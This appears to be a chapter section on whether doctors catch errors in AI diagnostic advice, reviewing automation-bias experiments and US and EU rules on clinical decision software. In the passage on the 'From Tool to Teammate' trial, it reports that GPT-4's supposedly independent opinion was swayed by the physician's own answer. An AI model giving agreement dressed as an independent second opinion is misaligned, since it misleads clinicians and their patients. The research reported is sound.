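In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help doctors notice an AI's errors, as many designers had hoped. They asked 457 US clinicians to judge written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When clinicians also saw a heat map of the X-ray regions behind the prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The biased models' maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the disease, yet the difference of about two points could easily be chance.

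One possible reason is that doctors don't study an explanation more closely when the advice is unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues, some of whom developed the AI Clinician, tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive care doctors in a simulation suite (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, 2024). The doctors looked longer at unsafe treatment recommendations than at safe ones, which suggests they noticed something odd, but they did not pay appreciably more attention to the accompanying explanations. There was also no clear relation between how much they looked at the explanations and how useful they said the explanations were.

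Explanations in words might work better than colored regions on an image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short comments, and the third a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw little or no explanation.

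The figures from Spitzer and colleagues give little support for their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find errors, at least compared with a bare diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% with a bare diagnosis. With the ranked list, they gave GPT-4's wrong first choice 80.0% of the time. A list of five may look complete and discourage people from considering other diagnoses. These percentages come from at most seven cases per format, and some radiologists may have made the same mistake without help.

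Better advice may account for part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps raised its own accuracy on the 20 cases from 75% to 80%. When the researchers included only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit. That analysis left out the cases where the formats differed most, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

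### Doctors who saw the AI's mistakes in their patients

In these studies the doctors never learned which answers were right. A doctor in practice sees some patients again and might notice over time that a system's advice is unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 223 people who identified themselves as physicians on a recruitment platform.

Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. Half of the patients were labeled as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, and the instructions attributed these labels to an AI. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to recovery in both experiments. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no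 effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Useful drug, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
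| Useless drug, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the labels look accurate. They gave the drug to 89% of "high sensitivity" patients and 56% of "low sensitivity" patients, so about 65% of the first group recovered, compared with 48% of the second. A physician who compared only the groups' overall recovery rates would have thought the prediction was correct, as with the self-fulfilling survival predictions in radiotherapy. She could find the error only by comparing treated patients across the two groups. Giving the drug to all 30 "low sensitivity" patients would have led to about seven more recoveries among them.

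That explanation fails for the second experiment, where about 70% of both groups recovered whether or not the physicians treated them. A typical physician left 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, which is good evidence that the drug was useless. The physicians still rated it moderately effective, and more effective for the group with the better label.

The ratings of about 70 for "high sensitivity" patients are close to the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so some physicians may have based their ratings on that figure alone and ignored patients who recovered without treatment. This error is common in judging treatments and can occur without an AI. An earlier version of the study, in which members of the public saw labels not described as coming from an AI, had similar results. Neither experiment included a group without labels, so the results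 don't show that physicians defer to AI more than to any other source.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deference may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had been trained to follow established classifications. In a real clinic, they would have had each patient's history. But outcomes are harder to learn from in a clinic than in the experiment, because they arrive weeks later, if at all, and doctors seldom see 60 similar patients in a row.

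In the first experiment, physicians also rated the AI's reliability and answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI. Neither their ratings nor their answers predicted how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff who describe themselves as skeptical will catch its software's mistakes.

### Management decisions, and who should answer first

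Most of these experiments concern diagnosis, where one answer is usually right. In the United States, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did little to improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that, among 50 physicians, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better with the model.

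The same team then tested how well physicians decide what to do next. For a suspicious lump in the lung, for instance, the right plan may be an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to return, or repeated scans if the patient has a short life expectancy. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature Medicine* published in revised form in 2025, 92 physicians worked through up to five such cases. Experts had listed reasonable answers, each worth points. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those with only their usual resources scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 percentage points. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Nobody would be expected to name every reasonable step, so a score of 43% isn't a failing grade.

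This trial can't show whether the physicians filtered out bad advice, because the scoring did not penalize wrong answers. A physician who copied four sensible steps and two harmful ones from GPT-4 would have scored as well as one who wrote down only the four sensible ones. Longer answers also had more chances to earn points. The physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes more on each case, which could also have improved their decisions.

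In a follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether the doctor or the AI should answer first. They built a version of GPT-4 that gives its own assessment, compares it with the doctor's and comments on the differences. Of 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's opinion from the start, and 43 had to answer before they consulted it. The second group scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards. The first group scored 85%, and the difference between 85% and 82% could be chance.

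Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so this result doesn't establish that doctors should see it first. When advice is mostly good, any arrangement that leads doctors to follow it more closely will raise their scores, but the same arrangement could do more damage when the advice is bad.

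In the group where physicians answered first, Everett and colleagues saw signs that the physicians and the AI influenced each other. They had instructed the AI to analyze each case before considering the physician's answer, but its "independent" opinion appeared to be influenced by that answer. A doctor who pastes in her own diagnosis and receives agreement may therefore mistake it for an independent second opinion.

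There is less evidence from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a classifier could not tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. This suggests that those doctors were not just copying its assessments. It doesn't show that they rejected the bad ones, because the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot.

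### What could justify relying on the advice

Philosophers and clinicians disagree about what entitles a doctor to act on advice that she can't fully verify. On one view, she needs reasons she can check, because she is responsible for the decision and can't otherwise find out whether the software is wrong about this particular patient. Bjerring and Busch (2021) add in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* that a doctor who doesn't know why a system recommends a treatment can't explain it to the patient, who then can't make an informed choice. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites interviews in which many clinicians called the ability to understand and override a recommendation a non-negotiable safety feature.

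The experiments count against the simple view that showing doctors the reasons for an AI's advice makes them an effective check on it. Heat maps did not stop biased predictions from misleading clinicians. When the advice was wrong, doctors did no better with step-by-step reasoning than with a diagnosis alone. In the CORA study, errors were more common when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer.

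It seems fair to reply that these were poor reasons. A heat map marks where a model found something but not what it found there, and a language model's written reasoning may not be how it reached its answer. The risk graphs in the readable pneumonia model, by contrast, were the calculation itself. CORA's physicians also rejected 23 of 25 wrong answers when they found no support in the passages, so checking can work when the lack of support is visible. But asking for better reasons makes the requirement much harder to meet, because the reasons must be the ones the model actually used, bear on the answer, and look different when the answer is wrong.

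Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never required an explanation of why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and many treatments with a convincing explanation turned out to be useless or harmful. He thinks that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful tests of whether something works deserve more weight than an explanation of why. Durán and Jongsma take a similar position in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), arguing that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result if a reliable process produced it. Evidence of reliability includes technical testing, stable results when conditions vary, a record of successful use, and expert knowledge built into the design.

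If a system is right more often than a doctor, the doctor's attempts to correct it can make care worse. CORA's results give this view some support, since physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer than by choosing which to accept. In their meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that doctors with AI did not always do better than the AI alone.

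But a doctor can't tell from an average of 87.5% whether the patient in front of her belongs to a group for whom the system is usually wrong. A system's reliability also depends on where and how it is used. The Toronto kidney model lost its accuracy when the image format changed, and the pneumonia models predicted deaths in hospital well but would have been dangerous for deciding who could go home. London asks for tests of the specific use, which solve this problem if someone runs them. The physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues relied on a system with no record. By London's standard they had no justification for doing so, and they failed to notice its errors even with the outcomes on the screen. The reliability view therefore works only if an organization counts outcomes systematically, because individual doctors can't be expected to do it from memory.

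Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief in a result is not enough to decide what to do about it, as the choice between cancer treatments A and B showed.

In *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), Joshua Hatherley argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Relying on something means expecting it to perform, as one expects a thermometer to. Trust, on his account, also involves expectations about the other party's motives, and software has none, so it cannot betray a patient when it fails her. He worries that the trust between patients and doctors will weaken as doctors defer to systems that may be more accurate than they are.

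This dispute is partly about the definition of "trust", which no experiment can settle. A doctor can trust software under Lee and See's definition, which requires only an expectation of help. But Hatherley's distinction raises a practical question about patients, who trust their doctors partly because they expect them to catch mistakes. The CORA physicians caught about a third of the mistakes. If that is typical, a doctor who tells patients that she checks the software's advice is offering less protection than they probably imagine, even if she means well. She could honestly promise more if she also knew how often the system was wrong in her own hospital and who was monitoring it.

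### Comparing the safeguards

Asking doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice takes little effort, but the evidence that it protects them from wrong advice is weak. The CORA physicians and the general practitioners both answered first, and many still dropped correct answers. They might have done worse without that step, but neither study had a comparison group to test this. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. Recording the first answer does let a hospital calculate how often its doctors accept wrong advice and reject correct advice.

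Training doctors to use AI does not fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases if they wished. Half of the doctors received recommendations with planted errors in three of the cases, and they scored 14 points lower than the others. If the planted errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the drop on the altered ones was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the effect might have been larger without the course.

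Warnings about uncertainty have the most direct experimental support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI a similar test, again with wrong advice in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three language models from different families. According to the trial's abstract, this group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

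The result is promising because the rating did not depend on ChatGPT's own confidence. In the test of psychiatric triage, chatbots rated nearly all of their answers as highly certain, so a traffic light based on those ratings would have been green for nearly every answer. But other models can probably detect a planted error more easily than a natural one, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped.

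Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the chest X-ray study, proposes that the AI handle the cases in which it is confident and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. This fits his team's finding, reported at the symposium, that assistance worked best when the clinician was uncertain and the AI confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. However, no clinician would see the errors the AI makes when it is most confident.

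A second doctor could catch such errors if she has not seen the advice. Suppose doctors miss a diagnosis 20% of the time on their own and 55% after wrong advice. If two doctors both see the advice and err independently, both will be wrong in 0.55 × 0.55, or 30%, of cases. If the second doctor does not see it, that falls to 0.55 × 0.20, or 11%. Both figures are optimistic, because a case that misleads one doctor is more likely to mislead another, and someone still has to settle the disagreements. A second reading also takes up a doctor's time, so a hospital might use it only for decisions that are hard to reverse and for a random sample of the rest, to measure how often the first doctor follows wrong advice.

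## US and EU rules on what software may recommend and must disclose

The experiments cast doubt on whether doctors catch an AI's errors even when they can see its reasons. US law still exempts some clinical decision support from medical-device regulation if a professional can review the basis for its advice. Separate federal rules require suppliers of hospital record systems to disclose how their predictive models work, but only until 28 December 2026. The European Union requires more of developers and hospitals, though its main requirements for medical AI don't start until December 2027 or August 2028.

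### The four US criteria

Software intended to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device in the United States, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence from its maker. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of that category. To qualify, a program must meet all four of these criteria:

- **Inputs:** it does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns of repeated measurements.
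- **Information:** it displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
- **Recommendation:** it supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- **Independent review:** it lets the professional examine the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance does not bind developers, but they can expect the agency to act on it. The Toronto kidney model analyzes ultrasound images, so it would be a device no matter how well it explained its output. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, so more frequent input can make a program a device.

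To let clinicians review software's advice independently, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended use and inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and give enough detail about the data for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their patients. The output should also flag missing or unexpected values in the individual patient's record. These recommendations apply to proprietary software too. Developers of large language models would have trouble meeting them, since they seldom disclose all of the training text. However, developers may use other methods to support independent review, and the FDA does not review exempt software before sale, so a clinician may be the first person to test an explanation.

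### An exempt list and a regulated alarm

The FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. Its examples of regulated software include one that raises an alarm when a patient may have a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. Both programs use information about the individual patient.

| Criterion | Kidney treatment options | Sepsis alarm |
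|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Met: diagnosis, test results, demographics | Met |
| Information | Met | Met |
| Recommendation | Met: offers options from practice guidelines | Failed: gives a specific diagnosis or directive |
| Independent review | Met: names the guidelines, shows how the patient fits them, and flags missing data | Failed: supports an urgent decision |

The alarm's description closely fits the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts. The FDA can ask for evidence on software that counts as a device, but that evidence may not include a trial that measures deaths.

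Another example of exempt software, similar to Watson for Oncology, uses the patient's diagnosis and demographics to rank approved cancer drugs by the outcomes reported in clinical studies. It shows the basis of the ranking and the strength of each study, but the ranking doesn't account for what the patient wants. The exemption therefore addresses the problem of hidden evidence but not McDougall's objection to a single fixed ranking.

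### When software may give a single answer

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a program as a device if it gave its user one answer instead of a list of options, as the FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* recounts. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains why this was hard to apply. If only one antibiotic suited a patient, the developer still seemed to need to show other options. Adding options to fill out a list can do harm, because a weak option can look better beside a good one.

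The FDA changed its approach on 6 January 2026 and reissued the guidance on 29 January. The agency now does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy, known as enforcement discretion, is weaker than an exemption because the software still fails the recommendation criterion and remains a device in law. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, describes the agency's examples in these terms. The FDA could withdraw the policy without a change in the statute.

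The policy does not specify who decides that only one option is appropriate. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate", and the National Law Review adds that the guidance gives no method for judging it. The developer will presumably decide first, and the FDA may later disagree.

The examples suggest a generous reading. One program assigns each patient with chronic back pain to a single pathway, either conservative care or referral to a surgeon. Doctors could easily disagree about that choice, and so could patients with the same pain. Another program estimates a patient's risk of future heart disease, which is not a treatment option.

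Cancer treatments A and B are both appropriate, so a program that named only A should not benefit from the new policy. A program that listed A above B could meet the recommendation criterion without that policy, because the FDA accepts prioritized lists. A developer can therefore avoid the question of whether there is a single right answer by listing a second option, even if most users read only the first. One program described in the guidance uses patient preferences in proposing a treatment plan for cognitive impairment. The FDA allows such value-flexible software but does not require it.

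### Why urgency still matters

The FDA's 2022 guidance counted urgency against a program under the recommendation criterion. The agency now considers urgency under the independent-review criterion instead, reasoning that a professional with little time cannot properly examine the basis for advice. It also cites automation bias, which it expects to increase when people must act quickly.

Several of the FDA's paired examples differ mainly in urgency. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but it does intend to enforce them if the same program predicts an event within 24 hours. It also treats advice on chronic back pain differently from advice on acute pain after an injury. The non-enforcement policy covers a forecast of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant, but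 not one that uses near real-time measurements to guide immediate care.

Stricter rules make sense here because urgent advice leaves the least opportunity to notice a mistake. But it is still unclear what counts as time-critical. The FDA includes software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure, although such a warning might come days before the patient deteriorates. Slow decisions can also be unsafe, as the CORA experiment showed.

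### Why tools for patients differ

The exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals. Software that recommends care to patients or their families meets the definition of a device, even if it gives the same advice. The difference makes sense if a professional's review is the main protection, since most patients cannot judge whether a clinical study applies to them.

Software that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes from her food, blood sugar and planned exercise is regulated because its user is a patient and the decision is urgent. A doctor's involvement later in the day would not help if the dose had already caused dangerously low blood sugar.

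The FDA does not necessarily review a patient tool before sale, even if the tool is a device. The agency continues to apply older policies to such tools, including one for low-risk wellness products. Whether software is a device also depends on what its maker intends it to do, so a company may describe a chatbot as a source of general information and dispute that it gives medical recommendations. The 2026 guidance does not settle how the FDA would classify a service such as ChatGPT Health.

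### What HTI-1 required suppliers to disclose

Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), dealt with disclosure inside hospital record systems. It runs a voluntary certification program for this software. Hospitals need certified systems to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments, and 99% of them reported having one in 2024, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

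The HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required certified systems to support disclosure about predictive models. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) describes the rule's aim as letting clinical users judge whether an algorithm is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* lists 31 items of information under the rule, which ONC called source attributes, up from 14 in the original proposal.

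Developers had to make the required information about their predictive models available by 31 December 2024. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists items including the model's output, its intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. Other items covered known risks, external validation, measured performance and the schedule for updates. Users had to be able to open a plain-language version from the record system. Developers also had to analyze and reduce the models' risks. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC urged clinicians to ask their employers and suppliers to show them the information.

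Such a label, often called a model card, could have exposed the main flaw in the care-management score if it had listed the output as a prediction of next year's medical costs. It might have helped less with the Epic Sepsis Model, because a short description can give an AUROC without the definition of sepsis used to calculate it. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), record-system developers had to provide complete and current descriptions only for models they supplied as part of their products. A hospital that bought a model elsewhere could not count on receiving the same information.

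### Why the government removed the requirement

In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services, ONC's parent department, proposed ending these duties. The HTI-5 final rule, published on 28 October 2026, ends them from 28 December. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC scaled back its original plan, removing 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of 34. But ONC kept the plan to abolish model cards, and National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* confirms that the rule also ends the duty to manage the risks of predictive models.

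The department gave four reasons in its proposal:

- Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information, and there was no public evidence that even one had looked at it.
- The expected savings and improvements had not appeared.
- Technology companies outside the certification program did not face the same duties.
- Removing the burden would encourage innovation.

The point about clinicians has some merit, because doctors in the experiments did not reliably use explanations to detect errors, and a nurse is unlikely to read 31 items before responding to an alert. But a hospital committee choosing a model has more time and can use the information on behalf of all its staff. The department also proposed the repeal less than a year after the compliance deadline, which left little time for evidence of benefit to appear. Unequal treatment of competitors is a fair complaint,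 but it could equally justify requiring the other companies to disclose too, if Congress gave a regulator the power.

ONC expects developers to have more time for their customers' needs once the requirements are removed. The government estimates that the rule as a whole will save $1.5 billion, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). In its analysis, ONC assumes that developers will invest the savings in new technology and will not directly lower their prices.

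### Objections from hospitals, clinicians and California

The department received more than 6,400 comments. The American Hospital Association asked it to leave the decision-support criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Other commenters warned that deregulation would move work from developers to hospitals and clinicians, who would have to verify products themselves and negotiate for features they already had. Developers might then sell those features as optional extras.

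ONC replied that customers probably pay for these features already and may now be able to see what each one costs. That would help buyers who can compare suppliers, but it would be less useful to a hospital that keeps all its records in one company's system and would need years to replace it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made the most detailed objection in a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026). In 2022, his office had begun asking hospitals how they dealt with racial bias in commercial algorithms. Many relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and hospitals generally knew little about how the seller had built it. Some had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether this reduced bias. That check matters because the care-management score was biased even though it never used race.

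Bonta also pointed out that Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act still requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. A hospital can hardly do that if the supplier won't list the inputs. He argued that if model cards were hard to use, the government should have improved them.

His evidence of demand is weaker than his evidence of need. He cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. But people can value information they never read, and members of such a group probably care more about the subject than most clinicians do. The survey therefore doesn't refute the department's claim that few people used the cards. The hospitals' accounts of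 what they could not learn from suppliers are a better response to it.

### What hospitals can still demand

HTI-5 removes a certification requirement but does not forbid disclosure, so suppliers can keep the existing descriptions in their products, and hospitals can require this in their next contract. A developer that wants its software to stay outside device law also has a reason to explain its data and validation, because the FDA recommends providing much the same information for independent review.

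The failures in earlier cases suggest other contract terms. For a sepsis model, the hospital should ask for the exact definition of sepsis and the point at which the developer stopped counting predictions. It should also get access to the raw scores so it can run a silent trial. The supplier should give notice before it changes the model or the threshold, and the hospital should keep the right to switch alerts off and to publish what it finds.

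A large hospital group may get all of this, but a rural hospital with one realistic supplier has much less bargaining power. That was the best argument for a common federal minimum. Small hospitals could regain some bargaining power by negotiating together or by adopting a larger group's contract terms.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU defines regulated software more broadly. Under its medical-device rules, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale. The rules have no general exemption for software whose advice a doctor can review. The kidney program that the FDA exempts would probably need such an assessment in Europe.

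The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device rules require an independent assessment. Annex III of the act separately lists high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage and setting priorities for dispatching ambulances.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of training and test data, keep technical documentation, and design the system to record its operation. They must tell the hospital how accurate the system is and when it may fail. They must also check the data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. The developer of the care-management score would have had to consider whether cost was a suitable measure of need, although a careless assessment could still have missed the problem.

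The EU AI Act's article on human oversight requires developers to design the system so that its supervisors can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system in use and keep its logs for at least six months. The act sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch, so a hospital could comply even if its trained staff miss most of them.

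The duties for emergency triage were originally due to apply in August 2026, and those for medical devices in August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed both when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Emergency triage systems on the separate list now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The existing device rules continue to apply in the meantime.

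### What patients must be told

Most of these duties require disclosure to hospitals and professionals. Patients have narrower rights, which depend on where they live and how the software is used in their care.

| Rule | When it applies | What the patient learns |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030, since January 2025 | Generative AI writes a message about her health and no licensed professional reviews it | That AI produced it, and how to reach a person |
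| Texas SB 1188, since September 2025 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on her record | That the practitioner uses AI |
| Texas HB 149, since January 2026 | A provider uses an AI system in her care | That AI is involved, normally by the first treatment |
| EU AI Act, chatbots, since August 2026 | She deals directly with an AI system and this is not obvious | That she is dealing with AI |
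| EU AI Act, emergency triage, from December 2027 | A listed high-risk system helps make a decision about her | That the system is in use, and an explanation on request in some cases |

If an oncologist uses software to rank treatments and then discusses them with the patient in person, California's AB 3030 does not require the oncologist to mention the software, because the law covers AI-generated messages and exempts those that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. Texas's SB 1188 does require disclosure, and it also requires the practitioner to review the records that the AI creates. Another Texas law, HB 149, may also apply, but its health care clause refers back to a rule about people who interact with AI, so its effect on software that only the doctor uses is less clear.

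The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the systems listed in Annex III, but only when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes emergency triage, so a patient whom a triage system helped send home could ask the hospital to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A cancer patient could not use the same right for a treatment recommender that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since Annex III does not list it. EU data-protection law gives people further rights over decisions made solely by automated means, which would not normally include a treatment decision that a patient and her oncologist reached together.

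Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has barred AI products from using titles or wording that falsely suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The law protects users from mistaking a chatbot for a doctor, but it doesn't require disclosure of how often the chatbot misses an emergency. Similarly, a doctor can comply with the Texas laws by disclosing that she uses AI, without mentioning its error rate or that it ranked treatments by survival.

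### Voluntary guidance for US hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. They recommend that hospitals put someone in charge of AI, ask suppliers about testing and known limits, check for bias, train staff and monitor each tool after launch. They also recommend that hospitals tell patients when AI directly affects their care, seek consent where appropriate, and report safety incidents confidentially so that hospitals can learn from each other's errors.

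These recommendations cover several duties that HTI-5 removes, and they also apply to software from outside the record system. CHAI also offers its own model card, which 36 health systems were using, according to Bonta's letter. A hospital can ask any supplier to complete one, but the guidance is not a condition of accreditation, and a supplier that refuses breaks no rule.
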